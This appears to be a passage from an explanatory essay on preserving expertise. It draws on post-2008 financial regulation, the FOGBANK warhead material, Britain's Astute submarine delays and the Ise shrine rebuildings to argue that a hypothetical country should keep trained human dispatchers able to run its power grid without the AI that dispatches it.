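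The collapse of the palaces might not have been a bad outcome. In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James C. Scott argues that early states lived off their subjects' grain and labour, so many people may have been no worse off, or even better off, when those states fell. Mycenaean shepherds, for example, no longer had to account to the palace for their wool. Farmers left no written opinions from before or after the collapse, but Waal notes that archaeologists have found prosperity and trade after it in places such as Lefkandi and Knossos. Cline objects to accounts that describe the collapse only as a "transformation", because they play down how many people suffered. The fall in population supports him, although drought and disease could have caused much of it even if the palaces had survived.

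The palace may not have been a critical system for many Mycenaeans. A farmer whose palace had burned down still had land, seed and neighbours who knew how to grow food. Most people in a modern city have none of these, and their water stops soon after the pumps lose power.

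## How regulators relearned finance after 2008

People in modern cities also depend on payments and credit, so their governments could not let the banks fail as the palaces had. When the American financial system nearly collapsed in September 2008, officials had to work out what was wrong with it while keeping it running. This is probably the closest modern case to Lorania's. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, concluded in January 2011 that officials "did not have a clear grasp of the financial system". Some of what they later learned was new to them, not relearned, because the products that confused them had become common only in the previous decade.

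### What officials could not see

A credit default swap works like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults. The insurer AIG had sold this protection on about $79 billion of mortgage-related securities without having to set money aside, and it could not meet its obligations when house prices fell. The government eventually committed more than $180 billion to AIG, partly because nobody knew who else would fail if it did. Regulators knew just as little about Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008. Lehman had more than 900,000 derivatives contracts (swaps and similar agreements) and 209 subsidiaries in 21 countries, according to Fleming and Sarkar. A month before it failed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still asking what exposures those contracts created.

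Some of the missing information existed in a private register of default swaps kept by DTCC, a company that processes trades for the financial industry. Rumours put the payments due on swaps that insured Lehman's own debt at up to $400 billion, but DTCC's records suggested about $6 billion. According to Finextra's *DTCC closes out Lehman bankruptcy*, $72 billion of swaps ultimately led to net payments of about $5.2 billion. Most of the contracts cancelled out because many firms had both bought and sold protection.

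These figures help with a dispute about the role of credit default swaps in the crisis. Peter Wallison, a dissenting member of the commission quoted by ThinkAdvisor (2011), said the commission had found no evidence that the swaps spread the crisis between firms, and called AIG an outlier. The majority thought that millions of unseen contracts had increased the panic. Both could be right, since lenders who can't tell which firms are in danger may stop lending to all of them, even if the actual debts are modest.

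Mortgage securities carried a different hidden risk. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of loans or other debts that a bank divides into slices, called tranches. Suppose 100 loans should each pay $1,000, and the senior tranche has first claim on $80,000. It loses money only if more than 20 loans default. If each loan has a 10% chance of defaulting, independently of the others, the senior tranche has a less than 0.1% chance of losing money. That chance rises to almost 7% if the true default rate is 15%, and to 10% if the default rate is still 10% but the loans all succeed or fail together. Banks then built new CDOs out of tranches of old ones, which compounded any mistake. In its chapter on CDOs, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that mortgage securities had fallen together, and that banks such as Citigroup and Merrill Lynch lost heavily because they had believed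 their own models.

Officials also knew little about how firms borrowed from day to day. In a repurchase agreement, or repo, a firm sells securities and promises to buy them back at a slightly higher price, often the next morning. This is in effect a short loan with the securities as collateral. At the end of 2007 the investment bank Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of its own capital and was borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight, so its lenders could bring it down within days by refusing to renew the loans.

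But ignorance was only part of the problem. The commission wrote in its account of the CDO boom that supervisors had recognised early that CDOs and default swaps could concentrate risk, but reacted weakly. It concluded overall that regulators had "ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it".

### Flaws that are too hard to find

Full disclosure would not have exposed every flaw. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) argue that a seller could hide bad loans in a large set of securities so well that no practical amount of computing would reveal it, even if the contents of every security were public. They compare this to factoring. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but recovering the two factors takes much longer, and with 1,000-digit numbers it is hopeless.

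Suppose a bank sells 1,000 securities, each based on 100 loans. Each loan has a 50% chance of default, which is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic simple, and a security pays nothing if more than 65 of its loans default. Now suppose that 3,000 of the 100,000 loans are certain to default, and only the bank knows which kinds of loan they are. If the bank spreads them evenly, with three in each security, about two of the 1,000 securities fail. If it puts 30 in each of 100 securities, about 46 of the 1,000 fail.

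A buyer who can't recognise the bad loans has to look for a group of securities that share suspiciously many loans of the same kinds. Checking every group is impractical, because there are more than 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 securities out of 1,000. Cleverer searches might find a rigged group this small, but computer scientists know of no quick method that finds large, well-hidden ones. Arora and colleagues assume that none exists, which nobody has proved. They also find that the damage is smaller for ordinary tranches, which lose value gradually, than for all-or-nothing securities like these. They do not show that any bank rigged securities this way, and in some versions of their model a buyer could not prove the rigging even after losing the money.

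A regulator could avoid the problem without solving it. *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2010) proposes that sellers follow a fixed pattern for dividing loans among securities. Mathematicians can prove that certain patterns contain no tight clusters, so a bank gains little from choosing where to place the bad loans. The buyer only has to check that the bank used the right pattern, which is easy, though the loans themselves may still be bad.

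### Tools that showed officials more

In early 2009, banks faced "unknown but possibly very large losses", according to the OCC (2010), an American bank regulator. Regulators had their first success between February and May, when they put 19 banking groups through stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose if the economy got worse in specified ways. The groups held about two-thirds of US banking assets, and the Federal Reserve (2010) recalled going back and forth with them extensively over the information they supplied. Based on the tests, the Federal Reserve (2009) estimated that the groups could lose about another $600 billion in a deeper recession. Ten of them had to raise a total of $75 billion, according to headlines collected by beSpacific.

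Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke later said the stress tests had given investors credible information and helped restore confidence. Mortgage News Daily's *Bernanke Lauds Role of Bank Stress Tests* reports that by the time he spoke, the cost of insuring against a bank default had fallen by more than half since 2009. But the Treasury had also offered capital to banks that couldn't raise it privately, so that offer may have reassured investors as much as the information did.

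Other tools took much longer. Regulators cannot add up what a company owes if every database spells its name differently, so since 2012 an international system has given companies and funds a 20-character code, the legal entity identifier. The Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027* reports 3,076,180 codes issued by fiscal year 2025, up from 1,968,283 four years earlier. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American reform, required firms to report their swaps to databases that regulators could use. Dealers began reporting interest-rate and credit swaps at the end of 2012, and most other kinds two months later. In 2012, hedge fund managers also started filing confidential reports on their borrowing and investments.

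Repo took regulators the longest, although overnight borrowing had been central to the crisis. Dodd-Frank created the Office of Financial Research to collect and analyse data on risks to the whole financial system. The office did not issue a rule for collecting data on repo loans that two firms arrange directly, without a clearing house, until May 2024. The new data added more than $5 trillion to the $7 trillion that regulators could already see. Regulators therefore had no regular data on this segment, roughly 40% of the repo they can now see, for over fifteen years after Lehman failed.

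### Tools that left less to understand

Central clearing removes connections that officials would otherwise have to trace. A clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, and collects collateral from both. If 20 banks all trade with one another, they have 190 relationships, but a clearing house reduces that to 20. American regulators made clearing compulsory for many standard swaps from 2013. The best evidence for clearing came from Lehman's collapse, when the London clearing house LCH.Clearnet closed out Lehman's interest-rate swaps, with a face value of about $9 trillion, within weeks and without using up the collateral Lehman had posted. The disadvantage is that officials must now be very sure that the clearing house is sound.

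Regulators also simplified finance by banning some trades. In 2012 the European Union banned investors from buying default swaps on a government's debt unless they had a related risk to hedge. The market also became simpler as CDO issuance fell. Banks issued more than $500 billion of CDOs in 2006, Zuckerman notes, and issuance plummeted after the crisis. This probably made the regulators' job much easier because, in terms of the earlier catch-up model, the most confusing part of the system almost stopped changing while they studied it.

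Resolution plans, or "living wills", were meant to make large banks both simpler and easier to understand. From 2012 these banks had to explain how they could fail without a rescue, which forced them to map their own subsidiaries and gave them a reason to close unnecessary ones. The plans were hard to get right, and in 2016 American regulators jointly rejected plans from five of the eight biggest banks. When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a plan ready but arranged a takeover by its rival UBS instead.

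The best-known argument for simplicity is *The dog and the frisbee*, by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and Vasileios Madouros (2012). They point out that a dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze to the frisbee stays about the same. They thought regulators were responding to complex finance with more complex rules. The Basel rules on international bank capital had grown from 30 pages in 1988 to 616 in 2010. Yet in a sample of about 100 large banks, the simple ratio of capital to total assets had identified the banks that failed in the crisis better than the official measure, which weights each asset by its estimated risk. Because there is little data on rare disasters, a detailed model can fit the past closely and still predict badly.

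A rule that ignores risk rewards a bank for swapping safe assets for risky ones, so regulators ended up using it alongside one that accounts for risk.

### Archegos, gilts and Silicon Valley Bank

Later shocks give a rough test of what this achieved. In March 2021 Archegos, which managed the trader Bill Hwang's fortune, collapsed and cost its banks more than $10 billion. It had used total return swaps, in which a bank buys shares and passes the gains and losses to its client for a fee. This let Archegos make huge bets on a few companies without appearing among their shareholders, and each bank knew mainly about its own dealings with the firm. As a family office, Archegos did not have to file the reports required of hedge fund managers. American rules on reporting swaps on individual shares took effect only that November, more than eleven years after Dodd-Frank. Archegos had also lied to its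 banks, and a jury convicted Hwang of fraud in 2024. European regulators later traced the build-up of its positions in their own swap reports, so the data could have helped if someone had examined it at the time.

In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, and the price of its bonds, called gilts, fell sharply. Many pension funds had invested in gilts with borrowed money. As prices fell, their lenders demanded more collateral, so the funds sold gilts to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England stopped the spiral by buying £19.3 billion of gilts in under three weeks. The Bank had examined this danger in 2018, but prices fell much faster than the funds had prepared for.

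Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 for reasons that almost anyone could have followed. It had put its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. At the end of 2022 it had about $15 billion of losses on bonds it planned to keep until they matured, and only $16 billion of capital. Both numbers were in its published accounts, but those losses did not count in its capital ratios, so Haldane's simple ratio would not have reflected them either. Most of its deposits were uninsured. Customers withdrew $42 billion in one day and had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. The Federal Reserve's own review found 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. Signature Bank and First Republic also failed that spring.

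Better data would have helped most with Archegos. British officials understood how the gilt spiral worked but underestimated its speed, and American supervisors knew about many of Silicon Valley Bank's faults but acted too slowly. None of these shocks became another 2008, which suggests the reforms did some good, although central banks had to step in twice.

### The office that shrank

The United States has since cut back the Office of Financial Research, which it created to understand its financial system. The office says its staff will fall from the equivalent of 189 full-time employees in fiscal 2025 to 72 in fiscal 2026. Its data centre will shrink from 29 people to ten. The office expects to spend $62 million in 2027, down from $101 million in 2025. It has already closed a platform meant for different regulators to analyse data together. It hopes that AI tools, including a chatbot called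 ChatOFR, will free its remaining staff for harder work, but none of its published performance measures tests whether they do.

Republicans in Congress tried to abolish the office in 2025. Government Executive (2026) reports their argument that it was redundant because the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of senior regulators, could do its own research. But the council also planned to cut its staff from 35 to 27. Feldberg objects in *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system* that the council relies heavily on the office's data and analysis.

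The office also lost dozens of staff during President Trump's first term. It then took four years to grow from 111 to 189, or about 20 people a year. At that rate it would need about six years to get back from 72 to 189. This is a mild case of hysteresis, and it supports the pessimists' premise that institutions decay. The office shrank because fewer people wanted to fund the work of understanding finance once the crisis was well behind them, and the difficulty of finance had little to do with it. Lorania's voters might feel the same after twenty years of reliable electricity.

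### Which powers would Lorania still have?

After 2008, regulators could ban or simplify products, compel firms to disclose information, and hire people who had built the products. Lorania would probably keep the first power, at least in law. Its energy minister could order the dispatch AI to respect fixed limits on each power line, or to keep enough spare gas capacity to cover the loss of the largest reactor, without anyone understanding the rest of its reasoning. A regulator could also adapt Zuckerman's idea and approve only designs that are easy to check, instead of inspecting any system a company builds. A simpler system may not be practical, however. Borrowers could manage without CDOs, but Lorania could not run a simpler dispatch system if the grid company had closed the power stations that system needed.

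The power to compel disclosure would survive too, and it would be stronger in one respect. Supervisors could run a copy of the dispatch AI through a hundred simulated winters, whereas they could never have tested a copy of Lehman in simulated recessions. If their simulator was sound, these tests would show them where the AI failed, but might not show them why. In 2009 supervisors could question bankers about their figures until the answers made sense. In Lorania, the grid company could hand over every log and every number inside the AI, but none of its employees could explain them. Officials could question the AI itself, but they would need an independent way to check its answers.

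The power to hire the people who built the system would weaken the most. In 2009 the people who had designed CDOs and traded default swaps were still around, and the crisis had put many of them out of work. Lorania could hire engineers who knew how the company trained its AI, but they might have no idea why the AI called for a northern gas plant to be ready on a mild evening. It would do better to hire former dispatchers, who understood the job, but it could do that only while some of them were still alive.

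## Keeping expert teams and knowledge in reserve

Lorania could have avoided this race against old age by paying some of its dispatchers to stay and train successors after the AI took over. They would have formed an expert cadre, a standing group paid to keep and practise a body of knowledge whether or not anyone needs it day to day. Weapons laboratories, navies and a Japanese shrine already pay for something similar, and their experience gives some idea of what a cadre costs and how well it works. Two lapses, one in nuclear weapons and one in submarines, show what can happen without one.

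### The material that came out too pure

FOGBANK is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry on Trident missiles. According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, experts believe it is an aerogel, an extremely light solid full of gas, and that it sits between the two stages of the bomb. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made FOGBANK in the 1980s, and the government closed the plant once it had enough warheads.

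In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American weapons plants, began a programme to make the W76 warhead last another few decades, which required a new supply of a material called FOGBANK. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress, found that NNSA had kept few records of how FOGBANK was made and that almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. The only production facility that remained was a small pilot plant.

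NNSA recognised the danger and made a sensible plan to build a new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning how to make FOGBANK, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute that was easier to make. But the factory's schedule was unrealistic, and it opened about a year late after an argument over safety rules. The manager of the W76 programme could not settle the argument because the building belonged to another part of the organisation. NNSA stopped work at the pilot plant in 2003 to pay for other warheads, and resumed only some of it in 2004. It also dropped the substitute, partly because it was confident that it could make FOGBANK again.

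In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, staff found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time. TWZ reports that a 2009 article from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory explained the cause. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the new process made purer FOGBANK than the old one. The warhead needed one of the old impurities, and the original makers had not known that it mattered. NNSA had to change the process to make the material less pure.

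The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year late. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant in Texas on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills. The total was only about 2% of the programme's expected $3.1 billion cost.

In a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe. It blamed the difficulties on having to rebuild a complex factory after experienced staff had retired, and said the new material was at least as good as the old. The two accounts can be reconciled. NNSA had enough records to reconstruct the steps, but those records could not have included the role of an impurity that nobody had thought important, as with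 the vanadium in Damascus steel.

A writer at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that bad planning mattered at least as much as the loss of trained workers. The audit supports this, since the delay in opening the factory almost exactly matched the delay in the programme. But some of the bad planning reflected a loss of skill. Nobody had built a new manufacturing facility at the Oak Ridge site in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and prepare the equipment.

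The United States recovered FOGBANK without foreign help. It had the pilot plant, some records, and many laboratory staff who understood related materials. It could also wait, because the old warheads remained in service. In terms of the earlier coverage formula, it had lost one part while most of the neighbouring parts still had experts.

### Eleven years without designing a submarine

Britain lost much more of its design capability before it built the Astute class of nuclear-powered submarines. *The Future of the UK's Strategic Nuclear Deterrent*, a report by the House of Commons Defence Committee, quotes the government's view that an eleven-year break in design work after the previous class, Vanguard, "undoubtedly led to a loss of capability". The break came when the Cold War had ended and the government wanted to spend less.

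RAND, an American research institute, studied the programme for the Ministry of Defence in 2011. Employment at the shipyard in Barrow had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. The yard kept some workers busy with surface ships, but these were much simpler and did little to preserve submarine skills. The ministry had cut its own staff at the yard from 50 to four, so few of its people could tell that something was going wrong. Many companies that made parts for earlier submarines had also left the business.

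Some of the lost knowledge had never been written down. The drawings for earlier submarines contained little detail, and craftsmen used their experience to decide how to build from them. For Astute, designers used three-dimensional design software that produced very detailed drawings. The ministry expected this to save money, but few British designers knew how to use the software for submarines, and the remaining craftsmen had to learn to work from the new drawings.

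Work began under a £2.4 billion contract in 1997. By August 2002 the programme was more than three years late. In 2003 the ministry turned to Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, which provided about 100 designers and managers. Around a dozen worked in Barrow and the rest from the United States over a secure link. They set up the design software, helped produce the drawings and taught the yard newer building methods. An Electric Boat employee eventually ran the whole project at the yard.

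According to official figures from 2009, cited by RAND, the cost was £1.35 billion, or 53%, above the original contract price, and the first submarine was 57 months late. Lost skill explains only part of this. The original price was also unrealistically low, the ministry had handed responsibilities to a contractor that had never designed a submarine, and inflation was higher than expected. The National Audit Office's *The Major Projects Report 2009* (2009) also describes a decision to build the second to seventh submarines more slowly, which saved £139 million at first but added a net £400 million in the long run.

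BAE Systems, which owns the Barrow yard, told the committee that if such a gap happened again, the loss of expertise was "likely to be irreversible". BAE sells submarines, so it had an interest in saying this, and Britain had recovered from the first gap, although it needed American help. The warning is more convincing about suppliers. The gap reduced the number of British manufacturers of heavy pressure vessels, which submarine reactors need, from five to two, and the number later fell to one. If the last one had closed, its staff might have been hard to bring back together.

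A few companies paid to keep their own expertise in reserve. MacTaggart Scott, a small supplier, kept its design team on research work through three years of losses, and its managing director said the gap had nearly put it out of business. Another supplier, Weir Strachan and Henshaw, kept its skills in use by working on non-nuclear submarines for export.

### What continuity costs

Britain has since tried to keep its submarine industry in steady work. The industry told the committee that it needed to build a submarine at least every 22 months. When the government postponed the replacement for Vanguard, it slowed the Astute programme again, partly to avoid another gap and partly to save money in the short term. According to the National Audit Office's *The Major Projects Report 2011*, this added £200 million to the cost and delayed the submarines by an average of 28 months. UK Defence Journal's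 *Serious risks identified in new British submarine project* reports that the government is now committed to building one every 18 months, but that MPs are concerned about finding enough workers.

Comparing the £200 million with the £1.35 billion overrun overstates the savings from continuity, because the overrun had other causes and Britain saved money during the gap by not paying for a design team. RAND concluded that governments should work out the cost of such gaps in advance, but need not always avoid them. The Defence Committee likewise thought it would be wrong to build extra attack submarines only to preserve skills.

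The US Navy faced the same choice a few years later, when it had no nuclear submarine design under way for the first time since the 1950s. RAND's *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007) recommended starting the next design early and spreading it over more years or, if that seemed too risky, paying for more designers than the Navy currently needed. The first option is usually better for the designers' skills because it gives them real work.

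### Could the world forget how to make the bomb?

The best-known argument about losing such skills is "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. They interviewed weapons designers and concluded that nuclear weapons could, in one sense, be uninvented if those skills were lost. Designers depend on tacit knowledge, which they learn through practice and from other practitioners, and which written records do not fully capture. Their computer programs only approximate a nuclear explosion, so designers have to judge when to trust the results, and they learn to do this over years of work with experienced colleagues.

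History provides some evidence that essential knowledge can't all be written down. Britain took almost six years to develop its first atomic bomb, from 1947 to 1952, while the American project took about three. British scientists had worked on the American bomb, so Britain should have been much quicker if written knowledge were enough. But Britain also spent far less and had to build its own reactors to produce plutonium, so missing tacit knowledge was not the only reason it took longer.

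An article in The Independent put the argument more plainly. If designers died without training successors, people could recreate their knowledge only through a process similar to the original invention, which would be "much harder than commonly thought" but still possible. This supports a weaker form of the pessimists' case, in which recovery is slow and expensive. The original invention took a rich country about three years, and a second group would at least know that it could be done.

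Some people would welcome a loss of expertise in nuclear weapons. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament harder to reverse. A country that wants to be able to reverse its decisions has to prevent the same loss of knowledge.

### Bomb designers without bombs to test

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, and a law for the 1994 fiscal year required the government to find a way to maintain its weapons without such tests. The resulting program, called stockpile stewardship, probably maintains the largest expert cadre in the world. Its scientists simulate explosions on supercomputers, take old warheads apart to look for signs of ageing, study data from past tests, and carry out experiments too small to start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction. Every year the directors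 of the weapons laboratories must report whether the weapons still work and whether confirming this requires a full nuclear test.

This gives designers real problems to solve and requires them to defend their judgement. The main weakness is that they never get to check that judgement with the most demanding test, a nuclear explosion. A designer who was 30 at the last explosion turned 64 in 2026, so nearly everyone now doing the job learned it without seeing one of their own designs explode. A programme can also preserve designers' skills and still lose those of a few factory workers, which is why FOGBANK ran into trouble even while stockpile stewardship was well funded.

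The laboratories also preserve documents. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and technical drawings from Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made most of the plutonium cores in American warheads until 1989. These records were much better than those for FOGBANK, but Los Alamos still did not complete its first approved replacement core until 2007. It had to set up its own production line and make trial cores, and there was little urgency, so the delay does not show how hard the records were to use. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) has devoted an issue of its magazine to preserving, protecting and sharing its knowledge, including new ways of teaching weapons work.

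### Stars, shrines and a very long proof

Simpler skills can be much easier to keep in reserve. In the late 1990s, the US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation, or finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, because satellite navigation was so much better. It began teaching it again in 2015, mainly out of concern that an enemy could jam or hack the satellites. Without satellites, a good navigator with a sextant, an accurate clock and printed tables can find a ship's position to within a mile or two, which is far less accurate than GPS but enough to cross an ocean.

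The Navy could relearn celestial navigation easily because the US Merchant Marine Academy had kept teaching it and the textbooks and tables were still in print. If every navy and merchant fleet had given it up for 60 years, people could probably still have relearned it from the books, but the first students would have had nobody to correct them.

Carpenters at Ise, in Japan, build new copies of the main shrine buildings every 20 years, next to the old ones. Craftspeople also remake more than a thousand treasures and garments. The custom dates from 690. The 62nd rebuilding was in 2013, and preparations began in 2025 for the next one in 2033. The interval is short enough for a carpenter to help as an apprentice at 22, do skilled work at 42 and supervise at 62. If the shrine were rebuilt every 60 years, almost nobody would take part twice.

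The rebuilding also lapsed once, for more than 120 years, during the civil wars of the 15th and 16th centuries. It resumed when Japan became more stable, which is encouraging, but carpenters had kept building other shrines and temples in the meantime. Ise is also an unusually easy case because the design is supposed to stay the same. A team that rebuilt Lorania's 2010 control room every 20 years would learn to run the grid as it was in 2010, even though that grid had since been replaced.

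Mathematicians have tried to preserve a proof while the people who understand it are still alive. Simple groups are the building blocks of symmetry, as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. In the second half of the 20th century, about a hundred mathematicians worked out a complete list of the finite simple groups. Their proof that the list is complete filled more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles. Daniel Gorenstein, who had led much of the effort, began a unified version of the proof with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume appeared. The series was still unfinished when the tenth volume came out in 2023.

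Rewriting the proof also improved it. One large section had relied on an unfinished manuscript, and in 2004 Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap with about 1,200 pages of new argument. A younger mathematician reading the scattered articles might have taken years to notice the gap. A proof checker could confirm every step, but people would still need someone to explain the ideas, as with the AI-generated proofs of 2026.

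### How many people would a reserve need?

Suppose Lorania wants to keep 300 qualified dispatchers permanently. Each trains for 10 years and then works for 30. In a steady state, 300/30 = 10 dispatchers retire each year, so 10 trainees must qualify and 10 more must start. Since training takes 10 years, there are 10 × 10 = 100 trainees at any time.

This assumes that nobody drops out. If 5% of trainees leave each year, only about 60% of each group will finish, and Lorania will have to recruit more of them. If 3% of qualified dispatchers also leave early each year, the numbers rise again:

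| Trainees leaving each year | Qualified staff leaving early each year | New trainees needed each year | Trainees at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10 | 100 |
| 5% | 0% | 17 | 134 |
| 5% | 3% | 25 | 201 |

A reserve might well have a high drop-out rate, because ambitious people rarely want to spend their careers preparing for something that may never happen. In the scenario on the last line of the table, Lorania would employ about 500 people. At $100,000 each, they would cost $50 million a year, or $5 for each of Lorania's ten million inhabitants.

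A government could also easily damage the reserve without noticing. If Lorania stopped recruiting for five years, and there were no drop-outs, the number of trainees would fall by half during the freeze. But the country would still have 300 dispatchers for ten years from the start of the freeze, because people already in training would go on qualifying. Over the next five years the number of dispatchers would fall to 250, and it would take decades to recover unless the country recruited extra people. Anyone monitoring the reserve should therefore watch trainee numbers more closely than expert numbers.

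### Giving the reserve real work

Practice may cost more than salaries. In one of the earlier models, people who had to do a fifth of their tasks without AI still lost most of their skill, and they had to do two-fifths without AI to keep about half of it. Lorania's 300 dispatchers once ran the grid every day. If they now ran it one day a week, each would get a seventh of the practice they used to have. Running the plainer dispatch system all year costs an extra $394 million, so running it one day a week would cost $56 million, slightly more than the salaries. Running it two-fifths of the time would cost about $158 million.

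A good simulator would be cheaper, and it is the only safe place to practise for a cold winter evening or a failed reactor. But people who have only used a simulator know only the problems its designers thought of. Lorania could have the cadre run the real grid one region at a time and practise for emergencies on the simulator. The cadre could also work out its own dispatch orders every day, without carrying them out, and investigate where they differed from the AI's.

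The cadre's practice has to resemble the job. Designers at the submarine yard in Barrow had work during the gap, but it was too different from submarine design. The cadre also needs tools that don't depend on the AI, just as navigators have the sextant and Guix's developers have a tiny program they can check by hand. For Lorania, that means a separate simulator, readable records, and telephones that work in a blackout.

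Experts also need the authority to act on what they know. When the new FOGBANK factory missed its opening date, the manager of the W76 programme saw the danger and raised it with headquarters, but could not resolve it. A Loranian dispatcher who noticed something wrong with the AI's orders would be in the same position if she needed the minister's permission to take over. She should be able to switch a region to the plain system immediately and explain afterwards, without risking her career if she is wrong.

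Even an experienced team needs to test itself with the automation off. GAO notes that NNSA, reviewing an earlier warhead programme, had warned against the attitude that "we did it before so we can do it again", yet NNSA made much the same assumption about FOGBANK. Lorania should hold at least some of its drills without warning and let outsiders choose the faults. Otherwise the cadre might rehearse only a few familiar failures, as the airline pilots seem to have done.

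### Rules for services run by AI

Some recent rules and guidance contain parts of this idea. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to have tested plans for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function. The EU's AI Act will require the people who oversee high-risk AI, including AI used as a safety component in the electricity supply, to understand its limits and be able to stop it. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia and several other countries warned in joint guidance that relying on AI in industrial control systems can erode the skills operators need when the AI fails. They recommended keeping a way to run the systems without it.

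None of these requires a company to keep people who can do the work themselves. A bank could meet the European rule by switching from one AI supplier to another. That would protect it if the first supplier went bankrupt, but not if nobody understood either system. A Loranian overseer could know how to stop the dispatch AI but not how to run the grid without it.

Lorania could fill this gap through the grid company's licence. The licence would require the company to employ a set number of qualified dispatchers and trainees, give each a minimum number of hours on the real grid, and pass a yearly drill designed by the regulator. Unlike the moratorium on AI advice that Acemoglu and colleagues proposed, this would let everyone else keep using the AI, and the company could start before a crisis.

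### Objections to paying for a reserve

A reserve for one system, with one day of practice a week, would cost Lorania about $106 million a year, or less than $11 per person. But equally expensive reserves for a hundred systems would cost more than $1,000 per person and employ 50,000 people, which few voters would accept. The country would have to choose the systems whose failure would do the most harm in the shortest time, and perhaps share cadres for the others with its neighbours. It would also have to refuse public money to companies that called their ordinary staff a strategic reserve.

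Another objection is that the cadre's knowledge would go out of date as the grid changed. This is a serious problem for archives and retired experts, but less so for people who run part of the real grid every week, because they would soon notice if a new solar farm had made their methods obsolete. Running the grid would not necessarily help them understand the AI, though. The cadre preserves the ability to replace the AI, and Lorania would need other engineers to study how it works.

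A reserve could also make things worse by giving people false confidence. If the minister believes that 300 dispatchers can take over at any moment, she may let the company close the old gas plants or connect millions of car batteries that only the AI can coordinate. The yearly drill offers some protection if failing it has consequences. Lorania could forbid the company to increase its reliance on the AI until the dispatchers passed the drill, which would give the company a reason to train them properly.

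Competition is less of a problem for a monopoly like the grid company than for banks or food distributors, which could undercut their rivals by cutting their reserves. A rule that applied to every firm in the country would remove that advantage over domestic rivals but not foreign ones. Even without rivals, reserves can lose funding to needs that seem more urgent, as the FOGBANK pilot plant did when NNSA moved its funds to other warheads. Lorania could pay for its cadre through a fixed charge on electricity bills, which a minister could not quietly spend on something else. It could also publish the number of trainees every year so that voters could see a cut before it affected the control room.
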